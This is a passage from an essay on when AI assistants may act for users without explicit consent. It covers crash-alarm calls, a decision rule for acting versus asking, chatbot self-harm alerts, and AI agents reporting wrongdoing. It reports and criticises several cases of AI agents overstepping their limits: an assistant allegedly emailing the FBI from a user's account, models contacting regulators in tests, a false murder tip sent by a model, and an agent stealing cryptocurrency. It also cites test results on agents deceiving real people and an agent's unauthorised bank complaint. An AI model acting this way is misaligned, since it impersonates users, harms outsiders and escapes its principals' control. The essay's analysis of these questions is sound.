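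The benefit of the alarms is less certain. Before eCall became compulsory, the European Commission expected it to reduce road deaths by at least 4%. The Finnish study estimated that it had prevented about one death between 2019 and 2023, when relatively few cars had it, and could not identify the accident. Reed also cites a Swedish study that found responses were no faster and injury outcomes no better after automatic eCalls than after ordinary telephone calls. Averages can mislead here because the alarms matter most in the few crashes that nobody else sees, as Sidorska's rescue shows.

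### Two interpretations of one silence

George Dillon, aged 19, was alone when he hit a tree on a country road in Hampshire in May 2023. According to *George Dillion* (Charles, 2024), a coroner's report whose title misspells his surname, his iPhone called the police at 22:26 and gave an accurate location. The operator heard no sounds of distress and logged that nobody had made a direct request. The police rang back and reached voicemail, then tried to find out who owned the phone. They had still not sent a car when a member of the public rang at 22:45. Dillon's injuries were unsurvivable, so the delay did not cause his death.

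The phone called because he didn't respond, but the operator took his silence to mean that nothing confirmed an emergency. The operator's caution was understandable, because phones and watches often raised false alarms and gave inaccurate locations. But EENA points out that responding only to verified accidents defeats much of the purpose of eCall, which is to get help to people who can't speak. The same is true of automated calls from phones. The National Police Chiefs' Council (2024) replied to the coroner that it was setting up a group to agree a national position on these calls.

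The wording of the recorded message may not help operators. Fire and Emergency New Zealand warns its staff that the message says the owner "has been in a severe car crash", although the phone has only detected a sudden deceleration. "May have been in a crash" would be more accurate. The message at least makes clear that a device is calling, so nobody mistakes it for the owner's voice.

An invented example shows how much her silence tells the operator. Suppose that a phone's crash sensors trigger 1,000 times, and 50 of these triggers (5%) are real crashes. Of the 50 victims, 90% stay silent through the alarm, as do 10% of the other 950 people. The phone then makes 45 calls for real victims and 95 for people who are fine. The chance that a silent owner has crashed is therefore

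45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

When nobody stops the alarm, the probability of a real emergency rises from 5% to about 32%, because a conscious person who hears the alarm will usually stop it. Most of the calls are still false, but a roughly one-in-three chance that someone is dying is a good reason to send a car, and few people would feel wronged to learn afterwards that the police had come to check on them.

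How strongly an unanswered alarm indicates a real crash depends on how many unhurt people notice it. If 60% of unhurt skiers miss the alarm because their phones are in inside pockets, and everything else stays the same, the chance that the crash is real rises only to about 7% when nobody responds. A dispatcher could reasonably treat an unanswered alarm on a ski slope differently from one beside a mountain road at night.

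A person's silence after a crash alarm is evidence that she can't answer, not a new decision to accept help. If she can't answer, a Pixel owner's earlier permission takes effect, or the emergency itself justifies the call.

### The unread email

Suppose Hanna's assistant emails her at two o'clock: "I'll tell Tom yes at three unless you object." Most people don't read every email within an hour, whatever they think of the proposal. Say the assistant starts out 80% sure that she wants to go, and that 70% of people who would agree stay silent for that hour, as do 75% of those who would object. (These numbers are invented too.) After an hour without a reply, the chance that she wants to go is about 79%, so the assistant has learned almost nothing from her silence.

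A conscious person is unlikely to ignore a loud alarm, but not replying to an email is normal. A driver's silence after a crash alarm therefore suggests that they are unconscious and probably need an ambulance. If Hanna doesn't reply to an email about Tom's choice of restaurant, she may be in a meeting, and her silence doesn't show whether she likes the choice. Even if a read receipt shows that she opened the message, she may still be thinking about it.

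A veto window can still work for ordinary messages if Hanna has agreed to it beforehand. She might tell her assistant to announce each acceptance at breakfast, when she always checks her phone, and send it at noon unless she stops it. Her silence would then mean what she had chosen it to mean, and she would have enough time to object. If a company switched on this arrangement for all its users, it would be treating their inattention as permission. An agent also should not use a veto window for something that would be hard to undo and could wait until she has answered.

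### A rule for acting or asking

In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, set out how a program should behave when it is uncertain about its user's goals. His example was LookOut, which read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, acted if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds depended on how much the user stood to gain or lose.

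A simple rule in the same spirit also accounts for the benefit lost by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the principal approves of the act, *B* the benefit if she does, and *H* the harm if she doesn't. Let *C* be the burden of interrupting her to ask, and *q* the share of the benefit that would remain after waiting for her answer.

Acting at once is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. If the agent asks and she answers reliably, she gets *qB* when she approves and avoids the harm when she doesn't, but pays *C* either way. Asking is therefore worth *pqB* − *C*. The agent should act without asking if

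*p*(1 − *q*)*B* + *C* > (1 − *p*)*H*

The left side is what asking would cost her, and the right side is the harm it would prevent.

Suppose Hanna's flight is cancelled, the last seat on another flight is about to sell, and she could cancel the new booking for €150. Now suppose she hasn't spoken to her brother for six years, and her assistant finds a letter of reconciliation among her drafts. The assistant estimates a 95% chance that she would want him to have it. If she wouldn't, sending it might end any chance of making peace on her own terms. Putting everything in euros is artificial, but it makes the comparison easy to follow.

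| | Rebook the flight | Send the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she approves, *p* | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Benefit, *B* | 400 | 400 |
| Harm if unwanted, *H* | 150 | 5,000 |
| Share that survives waiting, *q* | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cost of asking, *C* | 5 | 5 |
| *p*(1 − *q*)*B* + *C* | 365 | 43 |
| (1 − *p*)*H* | 15 | 250 |
| Result | Act | Ask |

The assistant is more confident about the letter than about the flight. It should still ask about the letter, because a mistake there would be much worse and her brother will still be there next week. With the nonrefundable €310 ticket to Dublin, the harm side would rise only to 31, so the rule would still favour buying it.

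While the seat is certain to stay available, *q* is 1 and the left side falls to 5, so the assistant should ring her first. With these numbers, the formula implies that the assistant should buy as soon as waiting puts more than about 3% of the benefit at risk, rather than wait until the last moment.

The rule also assumes that her answer is reliable. If she taps "yes" to the letter while half asleep, the assistant should ask again at breakfast.

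### What the rule leaves out

Consider an innocuous email like the one that annoyed Katie Jacobs Stanton. Suppose *p* is 0.99, *B* is 10, *H* is 50, *q* is 1 and *C* is 2. The left side is 2 and the right side is 0.5, so under the rule the assistant should send the email, only because asking would be a slight nuisance. The rule includes no penalty for making a decision that belonged to her.

One could repair this by having the agent count a penalty for taking the decision away, even when it guesses correctly. A penalty of 3 would be enough to make it ask Stanton. But a large enough benefit would outweigh any fixed penalty, so an assistant that was nearly certain Hanna would be happier married could accept a proposal for her. Hanna's right to decide determines who does the weighing, rather than being one more thing to weigh, and she keeps that right even if she weighs her own happiness badly.

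The rule can still be useful. If Hanna tells her assistant to use its judgement about travel up to €400, the rule is a sensible way to do that. It can also help when nobody can reach her and the legal conditions for urgent action are met. In both cases, something other than the arithmetic gives the agent a reason to decide. People who find this too strict can give their assistants wider permissions in a sentence or two.

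The agent also estimates *p* itself. For the letter, the rule would switch from asking to sending once *p* rose above about 0.991. A slightly overconfident assistant that puts the chance at 99.5% when it is really 95% would send it. Its maker could check for overconfidence by comparing past estimates with what users later said. Of the acts the assistant rated 95% likely to be welcome, about 95% should have been. This would reveal general overconfidence, but there are few past cases to check for rare acts with serious consequences, where a small error matters most.

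*B* and *H* cover only effects on the principal. A false crash alarm barely affects the unhurt skier, but the dispatcher in Cook County spends her shift calling people back. Hanna's brother would also have to deal with a letter she didn't mean to send. An agent should count these effects on other people even if Hanna approves.

### Chatbots and users in danger

Chatbots also encounter people whose lives may be at risk, but these people are usually awake and typing. The alarm comes from something they wrote.

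In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts if both agree. If automated systems detect signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they find acute distress, OpenAI notifies the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. The company accepted that some alerts would be false but thought it better to warn a parent than to stay silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, such as when a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

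In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering letting adults opt in to having ChatGPT contact someone they had chosen in severe cases. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In December 2025, Anthropic described a banner in Claude that appears when a user seems to be at risk and points to helplines, leaving the user to decide whether to call.

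These arrangements involve different kinds of consent. An adult who names her sister as a contact has given standing permission, like the walker who sets a Safety Check. While she is well, she can choose someone she trusts, and she should also be able to say how much of a conversation her sister may learn about. If she might object during a crisis, she could decide in advance whether the alert should go ahead anyway, as some people with bipolar disorder do in self-binding directives.

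A teenager's consent is weaker, because a parent may make linking the accounts a condition of using ChatGPT. The teenager can unlink them, but OpenAI then tells the parent. Parents have their own responsibility for a child's safety, which can justify an alert that the child doesn't want. But if a girl is in despair because of what her father does to her, an alert to him could make things worse. OpenAI says it shares only the information needed to support the teenager's safety, but he would learn even from a bare notice that she has been confiding in ChatGPT.

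A company that contacts emergency services about someone who has made no arrangement for this is intervening without consent. The case for intervening is strongest when the situation resembles a crash, in that the person may die within the hour and can't be relied on to get help herself. Unlike Dillon, she may be able to refuse, and reporting people to the authorities against their wishes raises further problems. A company that intervenes too readily will also teach its users not to tell a chatbot when they are in trouble.

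The chatbot can usually ask her first whether she would like to message her sister. In most conversations it can wait a few minutes for her answer, and the question may itself help. If she has just written that she has taken an overdose, she could die while it waits. Silence after that message is alarming, whereas silence after an ordinary sad conversation at midnight probably means she has gone to bed.

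## An accusation sent from the user's own account

In September 2026 a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's own Gmail account without permission. The story spread after Katie Miller shared screenshots of the discussion on X on 20 September. Her post drew more than 8.2 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). In the screenshots, ChatGPT appears to admit searching the account for FBI contacts and writing and sending an email, and to promise not to send anything else without an explicit instruction.

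Nobody has independently confirmed that ChatGPT sent the email. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* could not verify the claim, and the original Reddit post is no longer online. Neither OpenAI nor the FBI appears to have confirmed or denied it. ChatGPT's apparent confession is weak evidence, because a chatbot can apologise in detail for something it never did, especially when its user has just accused it. A copy in the account's sent folder would be much better evidence. One commenter called the story fake based on the outdated belief that ChatGPT can only chat. It could already send text messages from a user's Mac, although by default only after the user approved them.

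Hindustan Times does not report what the email said, so the email may not have contained an accusation. But an assistant that can write to the police can affect many people besides its user, including anyone it accuses, any victims, and the officers who must decide whether to act. The company that built the assistant also has its own interests.

### Eighteen thousand euros in invoices

Suppose Hanna is the treasurer of a small charity, and her assistant is preparing the charity's accounts. It finds six invoices, totalling €18,000, from a company whose registered address is the home of Paul, the charity's director. Paul may be stealing, or the trustees may have approved the work at a meeting whose only minutes are on paper in Hanna's desk.

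The assistant could list the invoices for Hanna and ask whether the trustees know about them. She may be able to explain them in a sentence. If she can't, she can check the minutes, talk to another trustee or go to the charity regulator herself. The main risk is that Hanna is part of the fraud, in which case asking would warn her.

If Hanna replies, "Just call it consultancy and file it," and won't explain, the assistant could refuse to help. It should refuse openly, because pretending to cooperate while leaving mistakes in the accounts would deceive her. Refusing keeps the assistant out of a possible fraud without accusing anyone, but it doesn't stop Hanna from finishing the accounts herself.

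The assistant could also write to the regulator in its own name: "I am an AI assistant with access to a charity treasurer's records." The regulator would then know that no person was vouching for the claim. But the assistant would be handing over records that Hanna had let it read for a different purpose. The regulator would also want to question a person, most obviously Hanna, so the report would involve her even if it didn't name her.

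Finally, the assistant could write from Hanna's address: "I am the treasurer, and I believe our director has been stealing from us." This would be the worst choice even if Paul were guilty.

### Why the accusation becomes hers

The regulator would treat that email as evidence from a witness. A treasurer who accuses her director has presumably checked the books, looked for an innocent explanation and decided she is sure enough to face the consequences. Hanna has done none of this. Because an accusation depends on the state of mind of the person who makes it, the assistant could mislead the regulator about Hanna even if it is right about Paul.

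Hanna would also face the consequences. Paul might sue her for defamation, and investigators would want a statement from her. Knowingly making a false report to the police is usually a crime. She would have a defence because she knew nothing about the report, but she would have to persuade people that software had written an email from her account in her name. If she disowned it, investigators might suspect that Paul had frightened her into changing her story.

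Even a user who would have reported Paul anyway loses the chance to decide when to do it, what to hand over and whether to stay anonymous. People who expose wrongdoing at work often make these decisions carefully, and many see a lawyer first. In the United States, a person who sues under the False Claims Act over fraud against the government may receive a share of the money recovered, but she must first file the case under seal. If an assistant emailed a newspaper in her name, it could damage her claim before she knew she could bring one.

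Hanna could check the invoices later and adopt the accusation as her own. By then, investigators might already have questioned Paul because they believed she had made it.

### Models that wrote to regulators

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 described a similar problem in tests. When users seemed to be doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged initiative, Opus 4 often took drastic steps, such as contacting journalists or law enforcement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes an experiment in which the model, working for a fictional drug company, found evidence that someone had manipulated clinical trial data and reported it to the US Food and Drug Administration, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a newsroom.

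The researchers had invented the fraud, so the model was right about it, but the experiment does not show how often a model would see fraud in an ordinary company's untidy records. Anthropic warned at the time that such reporting could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. Hanna's assistant is in that position because it does not have the minutes.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested several families of models on staged cases of misconduct and found that some reported it far more often than others. Models reported substantially more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or they had obvious alternatives to reporting. If a sentence in the instructions can change the result so much, people should hesitate to treat a model's report as a considered judgement.

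A model might also send an unrequested email for reasons other than reporting. In February 2026, Upstox said that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without authorisation in Anthropic's own tests (*Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage*).

O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a commentary on the 2025 results, predicts that once governments know an AI can inform the police, they will insist that it does. O'Reilly recalls a 1977 internship in the pay phone group at Bell Labs, where someone worked out how to count the coins callers had paid for calls that never went through. The manager told everyone to forget the conversation, because if regulators heard about it, they might make phone companies hand the money to the state.

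The prediction is plausible, since many governments already require teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse. But those laws concern a particular danger and rely on trained people who have usually met the child. A law that made every assistant report anything suspicious would subject all users' correspondence to a permanent search. Criminals could avoid the search by not using an assistant, so it would mostly cover innocent people.

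### A false witness in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false report to a real police website by filling in a form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page did not describe a suspect and that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

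Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sending a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. It explains that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. After reading the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis may change this view.

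Even if Anthropic is right about the model, a detective would have read the message as testimony. A false tip can send the police after an innocent man and raise a grieving family's hopes, but a model could easily fail to classify it as destructive because it deletes no files. An instruction not to send real people anything untrue would have worked better.

Police safeguards marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropiculitmately notified the police 81 days after the tip was sent, but 72 of those days passed before it found the tip, so the main failure was that nobody had noticed what the automated test was sending. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic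 reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the US government now requires AI companies to notify the people and organisations affected by such incidents.

In another evaluation, according to Search Engine Journal, the same model had instructions to stop before submitting a form. It submitted forms several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. "Stop before you submit" is therefore a poor safeguard unless the agent can identify which button makes the final submission.

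Anthropic and the police both confirm the Philadelphia tip, so the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for the FBI email. But the tip did not carry a real person's name. If the same sentence had come from Hanna's account, detectives would have had a real person to question, and she would have had to explain why she had claimed to be near a murder.

### The rules Anthropic and OpenAI have written

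Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has issued several versions of its Model Spec, including one in December 2025. Both documents distinguish the user from the business that builds a product on the model, such as an airline that uses Claude on its website. Anthropic calls this business the operator, and OpenAI calls it the developer.

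| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count | Anthropic's, operators' and users', usually with trust in that order | OpenAI's, then developers', then users' |
| Text in emails and on websites | Information, not orders | Information, not orders, unless someone with authority says otherwise |
| Harm to outsiders | Claude should weigh it, and should not harm or deceive outsiders for a principal | The model should refuse some harmful requests and limit side effects |
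| Acts nobody requested | Claude should hold them to a higher standard than requested ones | The model should stay within an agreed scope and pause for approval where needed |
| Reporting wrongdoing | Claude should rule it out for now unless authorised | The model should not make itself an enforcer of laws or morality |

The companies give different reasons for ruling out unauthorised reporting. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle once Claude has tried everything else, but rules it out for now because Claude's judgement is not good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has made no arrangements for reports by AI. It concedes that a good human professional would sometimes act differently. OpenAI includes whistleblowing among the goals that a model must not adopt for itself. Anthropic's rule could therefore change as models improve, whereas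 OpenAI's seems to rest on a view of what an assistant is for.

A hypothetical calculation supports Anthropic's caution. Suppose assistants read the email of ten million people, of whom 1,000 are involved in a serious crime. The assistants detect 90% of the 1,000 and wrongly suspect only one in a thousand of the others. They would make 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly 8% of the reports would be correct. The police could not investigate them all, and thousands of innocent people would be under suspicion. This is very different from a secretary making one report in her career, after months of seeing the same papers.

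If nobody asked ChatGPT to write to the FBI, the email would break both companies' rules. Anthropic's standard of honesty also covers outsiders, so Claude would still not be allowed to pose as Hanna even if Anthropic later let it report crimes.

### Loyalty and its limits

Hanna's assistant also has to avoid favouring its maker over her. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that the companies that train and deploy AI agents should be *fiduciaries*, as trustees and lawyers are. These companies would owe users a duty of loyalty, so they would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task and without undisclosed conflicts of interest. The authors consider this duty most important in areas such as health and finance.

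Genasci Smith and colleagues' clearest example of a conflict of interest is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in 2025 that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. The shopper gains convenience, but Amazon can learn what people buy from its competitors. In 2026 Amazon moved these abilities into Alexa for Shopping, which also recommends products. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the assistant weighs their interests against the company's profit margins and advertising relationships. The researchers don't claim to have caught Amazon steering anyone, but they argue that disclosure alone would not solve the problem, because users can't see the options an agent rejected.

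Developers have conflicts of interest about reporting crimes too. A developer afraid of being sued for helping criminals may benefit from an assistant that reports too much, while one that sells to businesses may benefit from an assistant that never reports its customers. An assistant could also find evidence against its developer. Under a duty of loyalty, the developer could not decide these questions solely by what was good for its business.

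One objection is that a loyal agent may harm everyone else. Wright (2026), in *AI Agent Hacked Into Crypto Wallet and Stole Funds, OpenAI Says*, describes an OpenAI research model assigned to update a cryptocurrency trading app. It broke into someone's wallet and took the money it needed to finish. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions, including attempts to deceive real people, in 19 of 122 cases.

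A trustee may not rob a neighbour to enrich the trust's beneficiaries, and she is not disloyal for refusing. The same limit should apply to an agent, so the model that took the money was not acting with the loyalty a fiduciary owes its principal.

The objection is stronger when loyalty requires silence. If Hanna and Paul are stealing together, an assistant that only refuses to prepare the accounts does not stop the charity from losing its money. Doctors and lawyers have faced similar conflicts for much longer.

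### When doctors and lawyers may speak

In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, which may mean warning her or telling the police. Some other states require therapists to do this, and others only permit it. British guidance allows doctors to disclose a patient's information without consent if not disclosing it would put others at risk of death or serious harm.

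Lawyers usually keep more secrets. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt, a lawyer may reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. She may also reveal a client's fraud if the client used her services to commit it and it threatens someone with a large financial loss. Lawyers normally keep past crimes secret. In 1973 two lawyers in New York State learned from a client where he had left the bodies of two young women. They kept this secret for months, even when one woman's father came to ask them about her.

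Many people find that silence hard to forgive, but without it accused people could not safely tell their lawyers the truth. A patient who fears his doctor will report him may stop describing his violent thoughts, and the doctor then loses the chance to treat him. Users of AI agents have a similar but weaker reason to want confidentiality. Hanna's assistant reads her mail mostly to save her time, and her freedom rarely depends on telling it everything.

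The fraud exception to lawyers' confidentiality fits the case of Hanna's charity fairly well. If she asked the assistant to disguise stolen money, she would be using it to commit the fraud, and her claim to confidentiality would be weak. But a lawyer can question the client, look for the minutes and take advice before deciding whether to disclose, and can lose her licence for disclosing too much. The assistant has fewer ways to check and no licence to lose, which is a reason to give it narrower exceptions or have a person decide.

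Even when these exceptions apply, doctors and lawyers speak in their own names, and no rule lets a psychiatrist warn the police in a letter signed with a patient's name.

### When someone may die tonight

In Florida, OpenAI itself reported a user to the FBI. Super Express' *25-latek planował zabójstwo byłej partnerki. Jego rozmowy z ChatGPT trafiły do FBI*, a Polish report based on the Palm Beach Post's coverage, says a 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. He described plans to abduct and rape her, and was also harassing her directly. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину* says OpenAI's automated systems flagged the messages and an employee reviewed them before the company contacted the FBI. Police arrested him in May. He later pleaded guilty to charges including stalking and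 making death threats, and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he didn't own a gun.

Nobody can know whether the report saved her life. Sending it was defensible because the threat was specific and repeated, a person had read it, and OpenAI sent the report under its own name. The man lost some privacy, but OpenAI did not write anything in his name. An alert about a user who is a danger only to himself needs a different justification, because there is no intended victim to protect.

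Suppose that Hanna is asleep when her cousin writes, "I'm outside Lena's flat. She won't see the morning." Her assistant should keep ringing her. If she doesn't wake, there is a strong case for alerting the police even without her consent, because the life at risk is Lena's. The assistant could report, "This is an AI assistant. The account I manage received this message at 1:14, and no person has reviewed it." Neither company's rules clearly cover this situation. An exception for imminent danger to life, like those for doctors and lawyers, would be reasonable.

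The best argument for writing as Hanna is that the police might ignore a machine. After George Dillon's crash, the operator who received his phone's automated call logged that nobody had directly asked for help. If an honest report had failed and there was nobody else to contact, a lie that saved Lena's life would be hard to condemn, just as few people would condemn someone for lying to a murderer about where his intended victim was hiding.

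But the lie could also cause serious harm. A dispatcher who believed Hanna had written would call her for details and, when she didn't answer, might send officers to her home instead of Lena's. Her cousin might later hear that she had reported him and come after her. Criminals already make false emergency calls to get armed police sent to a victim's address, a practice known as swatting. If agents could impersonate their users whenever a message seemed threatening enough, a criminal could trigger a false report by sending such a message to someone else's inbox.

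A threat to Lena's life could therefore justify the report, and in a rare case might excuse sending it under a false name. But it would be a poor reason to design assistants that can decide to use a false name. Developers and the police could instead set up a route for automated reports, with someone at the company available to confirm what the agent has seen.

### The call to the bank

In October 2026 an AI agent phoned a bank to make an unauthorised complaint, presumably trying to help its user. Vogel mentions the call in one sentence and does not name the bank or explain the complaint. The White House adviser David Sacks defended personal agents working in bank accounts, saying that customers had shared their data willingly and that these were "in no way cyberattacks". He has a point about access, but a customer does not decide to complain about her bank by letting an agent see her account.

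Suppose the bank had wrongly charged her a €35 fee. The call could get her money back, and she might be delighted. But a clerk would have to work out whether he may discuss the account with the caller, and then deal with a complaint that its supposed author doesn't know about. If the agent blamed a particular employee, that person would also face a small accusation.

The burden grows if many agents do this. People seldom sit on hold for half an hour unless something matters to them, so a bank can usually infer from a complaint that the customer is seriously unhappy. An agent can make the same call with almost no effort from its user. If thousands of agents disputed every small fee, banks would learn much less from complaints, and a customer whose card had just been stolen might have to wait behind those calls.

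Consumer advocates could answer that some companies make complaining tedious so that customers will give up, and that agents help customers persist. That is a good reason for banks to accept calls from agents that identify themselves and can show that the customer asked them to complain, but it does not justify an agent complaining on its own initiative. The agent here could have shown her the fee and asked whether she wanted to dispute it, since nothing reported about the complaint suggests it had to be made that day.
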